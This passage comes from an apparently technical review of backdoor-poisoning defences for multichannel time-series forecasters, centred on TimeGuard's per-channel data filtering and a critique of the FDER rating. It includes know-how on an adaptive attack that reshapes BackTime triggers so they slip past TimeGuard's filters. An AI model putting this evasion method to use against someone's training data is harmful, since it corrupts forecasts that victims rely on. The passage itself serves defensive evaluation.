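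The second reason, loss degeneration, concerns ABL and ESTI. Both rely on poisoned examples having a distinctive training loss, as they often do in classifiers, which tend to learn a backdoor unusually fast. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a FEDformer on poisoned weather data, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became almost the same within a few passes through the data. They suggest that a forecaster can fit the continuous false targets closely, so poisoned windows also reach a low loss. Overlapping windows make the two groups even harder to separate, because many contain only fragments of the trigger or the target pattern and are hard to fit.

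Nobody has tested whether either problem affects adversarial training, but dilution probably would. In a window with a complete trigger and target pattern, the target pattern fills seven of twelve steps in 107 channels, or 749 of the 4,296 forecast values. Adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most raises the average error over all these values. Activating the backdoor would change about 17% of them, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation can disturb the whole forecast, so the search may never come near the trigger.

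The budget for each reading doesn't depend on the number of channels, so dilution would affect the direction of the search but not its strength. A developer could search one group of channels at a time and measure the error only on that group. This would give the attacked channels more influence, but the computation would grow with the number of groups.

Loss degeneration should not affect standard adversarial training, which trains on every window without sorting them by loss. It could affect a forecasting version of A-ABL, the image defence that discards the examples with the lowest loss under perturbation. Poisoned and clean windows with the same ordinary loss might still have different losses under perturbation, but this too is untested.

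### Selecting reliable data in each channel

TimeGuard avoids dilution by deciding separately for each channel of each window whether to trust it. With $m_{t,c}=1$ if channel $c$ of the window at time $t$ is in the reliable pool and 0 otherwise, the forecaster minimises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\;\ell\big(f_\theta^{(c)}(X_t),\,y_t^{(c)}\big),$$

where $X_t$ is the full history, $f_\theta^{(c)}$ the forecast for channel $c$, $y_t^{(c)}$ the recorded future and $\ell$ the forecast error. The history keeps all its channels, including any triggers. The selection only determines which recorded futures the model learns to predict.

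TimeGuard fills the initial pool with windows that pass two tests in their channel:

1. A second model with the same architecture learns to reconstruct the history from the future. The attacker has planted a link from trigger to target pattern but not in the other direction, so the history should be harder to reconstruct in poisoned windows. TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error.
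2. TimeGuard measures how far each window is from its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours. The distance is one minus the correlation between two windows, with most weight on the steps where history meets future. Poisoned windows resemble each other there, so TimeGuard keeps the 20% that are farthest from their neighbours.

The forecaster trains on this pool for 10 passes. Over the next 90 passes, the pool grows to half of the windows in each channel. At each update, TimeGuard first picks windows that are far from their neighbours among the untrusted ones, then adds those with the lowest forecast error to the pool. The distance requirement matters because poisoned windows can also have a low error.

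The requirement appears to contribute more to the results than anything except the per-channel selection. When Nguyen and colleagues admitted windows by forecast error alone in the later passes, the triggered error fell from 39.3 to 22.9 and the clean error rose to 20.1. Omitting either or both of the two initial tests left the triggered error between 38.3 and 39.6, although they describe these tests as critical.

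TimeGuard's results vary by data set. On the weather data, it raised BackTime's triggered error from 15.9 to 66.5, and the clean error fell slightly. On the transformer data, the triggered error rose only from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as with PDB, and the clean error rose by 14%. TimeGuard's main advantage there is that it needs no clean data. On a larger data set with 2,352 traffic sensors, it raised SimpleTM's clean error from 32.8 to 39.9.

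TimeGuard did well against BadTime's trigger on the 358-sensor data, raising the average triggered error from 20.9 to 38.1. But in this test Nguyen and colleagues inserted a finished BadTime trigger into the data and then ran the training themselves. In the original BadTime attack, the attacker controls the training, so the victim could not have used TimeGuard.

#### An attack designed to evade it

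Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how TimeGuard selects windows. They extended BackTime's trigger generator to make the trigger easy to reconstruct from the target pattern and to make the poisoned windows less alike.

Against undefended forecasters, the modified attack was slightly weaker than ordinary BackTime, with a triggered error of 15.3 instead of 14.2. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' theoretical result that a backdoor works best when the poisoned windows are similar. Against TimeGuard, the modified attack was stronger than BackTime, with a triggered error of 30.6 instead of 39.3. The difference was largest on SimpleTM, where the error fell from 36.6 to 22.4. TimeGuard still gives substantial protection in this test, but an informed attacker can regain some of the attack's lost effectiveness. Optimising the trigger directly against forecasters trained with TimeGuard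 might regain more.

#### Cost, and a possible combination

On the 358-sensor data set, ordinary training took an average of 2,134 seconds, PDB took 3,073, and TimeGuard took 3,372, or 1.58 times as long as ordinary training. With 2,352 sensors, TimeGuard took about 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps would take roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training, or about six and a half hours on the smaller data set. One-step FGSM training would take a little over an hour on the same data.

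A developer could also combine adversarial training with TimeGuard's filtering. Adversarial training on poisoned records trains the forecaster to produce the attacker's target even under perturbation. If the developer searched for perturbations only against recorded futures in TimeGuard's reliable pool, most of those futures would be genuine. A-ABL combines filtering and adversarial training in a similar way for images, but it is an open question whether the combination would help a forecaster.

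### Correcting for lost accuracy

A defence can raise the triggered error without removing the backdoor, by making all forecasts worse. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "false win". In their BackTime results, for example, fine-tuning TimesNet raised the triggered error from 22.7 to 23.5, but it also raised the clean error from 19.5 to 23.0.

They therefore propose the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating (FDER), which subtracts the relative loss of clean accuracy from the relative gain in triggered error. With $C_0$ and $P_0$ for the clean and triggered errors of the undefended backdoored model, and $C$ and $P$ for the errors after the defence,

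$$\text{FDER} = \frac{\max(0,\rho_P)-\max(0,\rho_C)+1}{2}, \qquad \rho_P = 1-\frac{P_0}{P}, \qquad \rho_C = 1-\frac{C_0}{C}.$$

The rating ranges from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. For TimeGuard against BackTime on the traffic data, the unrounded averages give

$$\rho_P = 1-\frac{14.201}{39.303}\approx 0.639, \qquad \rho_C = 1-\frac{17.607}{18.048}\approx 0.024, \qquad \text{FDER}\approx 0.807.$$

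The published figure is 0.808, because Nguyen and colleagues calculate a rating for each forecaster and then average the ratings. The published ratings are 0.639 for PDB, 0.623 for fine-pruning and 0.594 for fine-tuning. On TimesNet alone, fine-tuning has a rating of 0.440, which correctly indicates a net loss.

This correction is especially important for adversarial training, which often raises the clean error. The next table applies the formula to four hypothetical outcomes on the traffic data, starting from a clean error of 17.6 and a triggered error of 14.2. The increases of 4% and 19% come from the Bay Area traffic and wind power experiments. For a forecaster that no longer has a backdoor, the table uses a triggered error of 35.6, which is how far the predictions of Lin and colleagues' clean forecasters were from the target pattern.

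| Imagined outcome of adversarial training | Clean error | Triggered error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors rise by 19% | 20.9 | 16.9 | 0.50 |
| Backdoor gone, clean error up 4% | 18.3 | 35.6 | 0.78 |
| Backdoor gone, clean error up 19% | 20.9 | 35.6 | 0.72 |
| Model always predicts the long-run average | 90 | 90 | 0.52 |

If defences were scored by triggered error alone, the useless forecaster in the last row would be the best by far. This could happen in practice, because too large a budget pushes a forecaster towards a constant prediction. Under the rating, the useless forecaster scores barely above no defence.

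### When the triggered forecast is wrong in another way

The rating measures accuracy only on clean inputs. On triggered inputs it measures only the forecast's distance from the attacker's target, so it does not show whether a triggered forecast is correct. The table compares three defended forecasts for a case where the true future value is 200 vehicles, the attacker's target is 240 and the undefended model predicts 225. It assumes that the clean error doesn't change.

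| Triggered forecast | Distance from the target | Distance from the truth | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 (no defence) | 15 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 40 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 280 | 40 | 80 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 140 | 100 | 0.95 |

The perfect forecast gets the same rating as one that is off by 80 vehicles, and the worst forecast gets the highest rating.

Something like this may have happened when Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard against a random trigger on the traffic data. Its triggered forecasts were 104.7 from the target pattern on average. Lin and colleagues' clean forecasters were 35.62 from the target pattern and 17.27 from the true values, so the true values were probably at most about 53 from the pattern on average. If the two studies tested comparable moments, TimeGuard's triggered forecasts must have been at least 52 from the true values, almost three times its clean error of 17.9. The trigger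 would then no longer produce the attacker's forecast but would still make TimeGuard much less accurate.

The same calculation shows no such problem for BackTime, where TimeGuard's triggered error was 39.3. Nguyen and colleagues also show individual BackTime examples in which the defended forecast partly recovers the true trend, but they don't report how far forecasts on triggered inputs are from the truth on average.

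The formula can also hide the fact that a defence has strengthened the backdoor, because it replaces a negative $\rho_P$ with zero. On the weather data, ESTI lowered FEDformer's triggered error under BackTime from 8.0 to 4.9. This clearly improved the attacker's control, but ESTI still received a neutral 0.500. Adversarial training strengthened clean-label backdoors in Weng and colleagues' image classifiers, and a forecasting study that reported only the rating could miss the same effect. Such a study should therefore also report the clean and triggered errors separately.

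The most informative metric to add would be the distance between the triggered forecast and the true future. By the stability argument, successful adversarial training keeps the triggered forecast close to the ordinary one. This is a stronger property than missing the attacker's target, but FDER does not measure it. Even a forecaster without a backdoor would lose some accuracy on triggered inputs, because BackTime overwrites the four latest readings of the attacked sensors. The fairest comparison is therefore with a clean model that receives the same triggered history.
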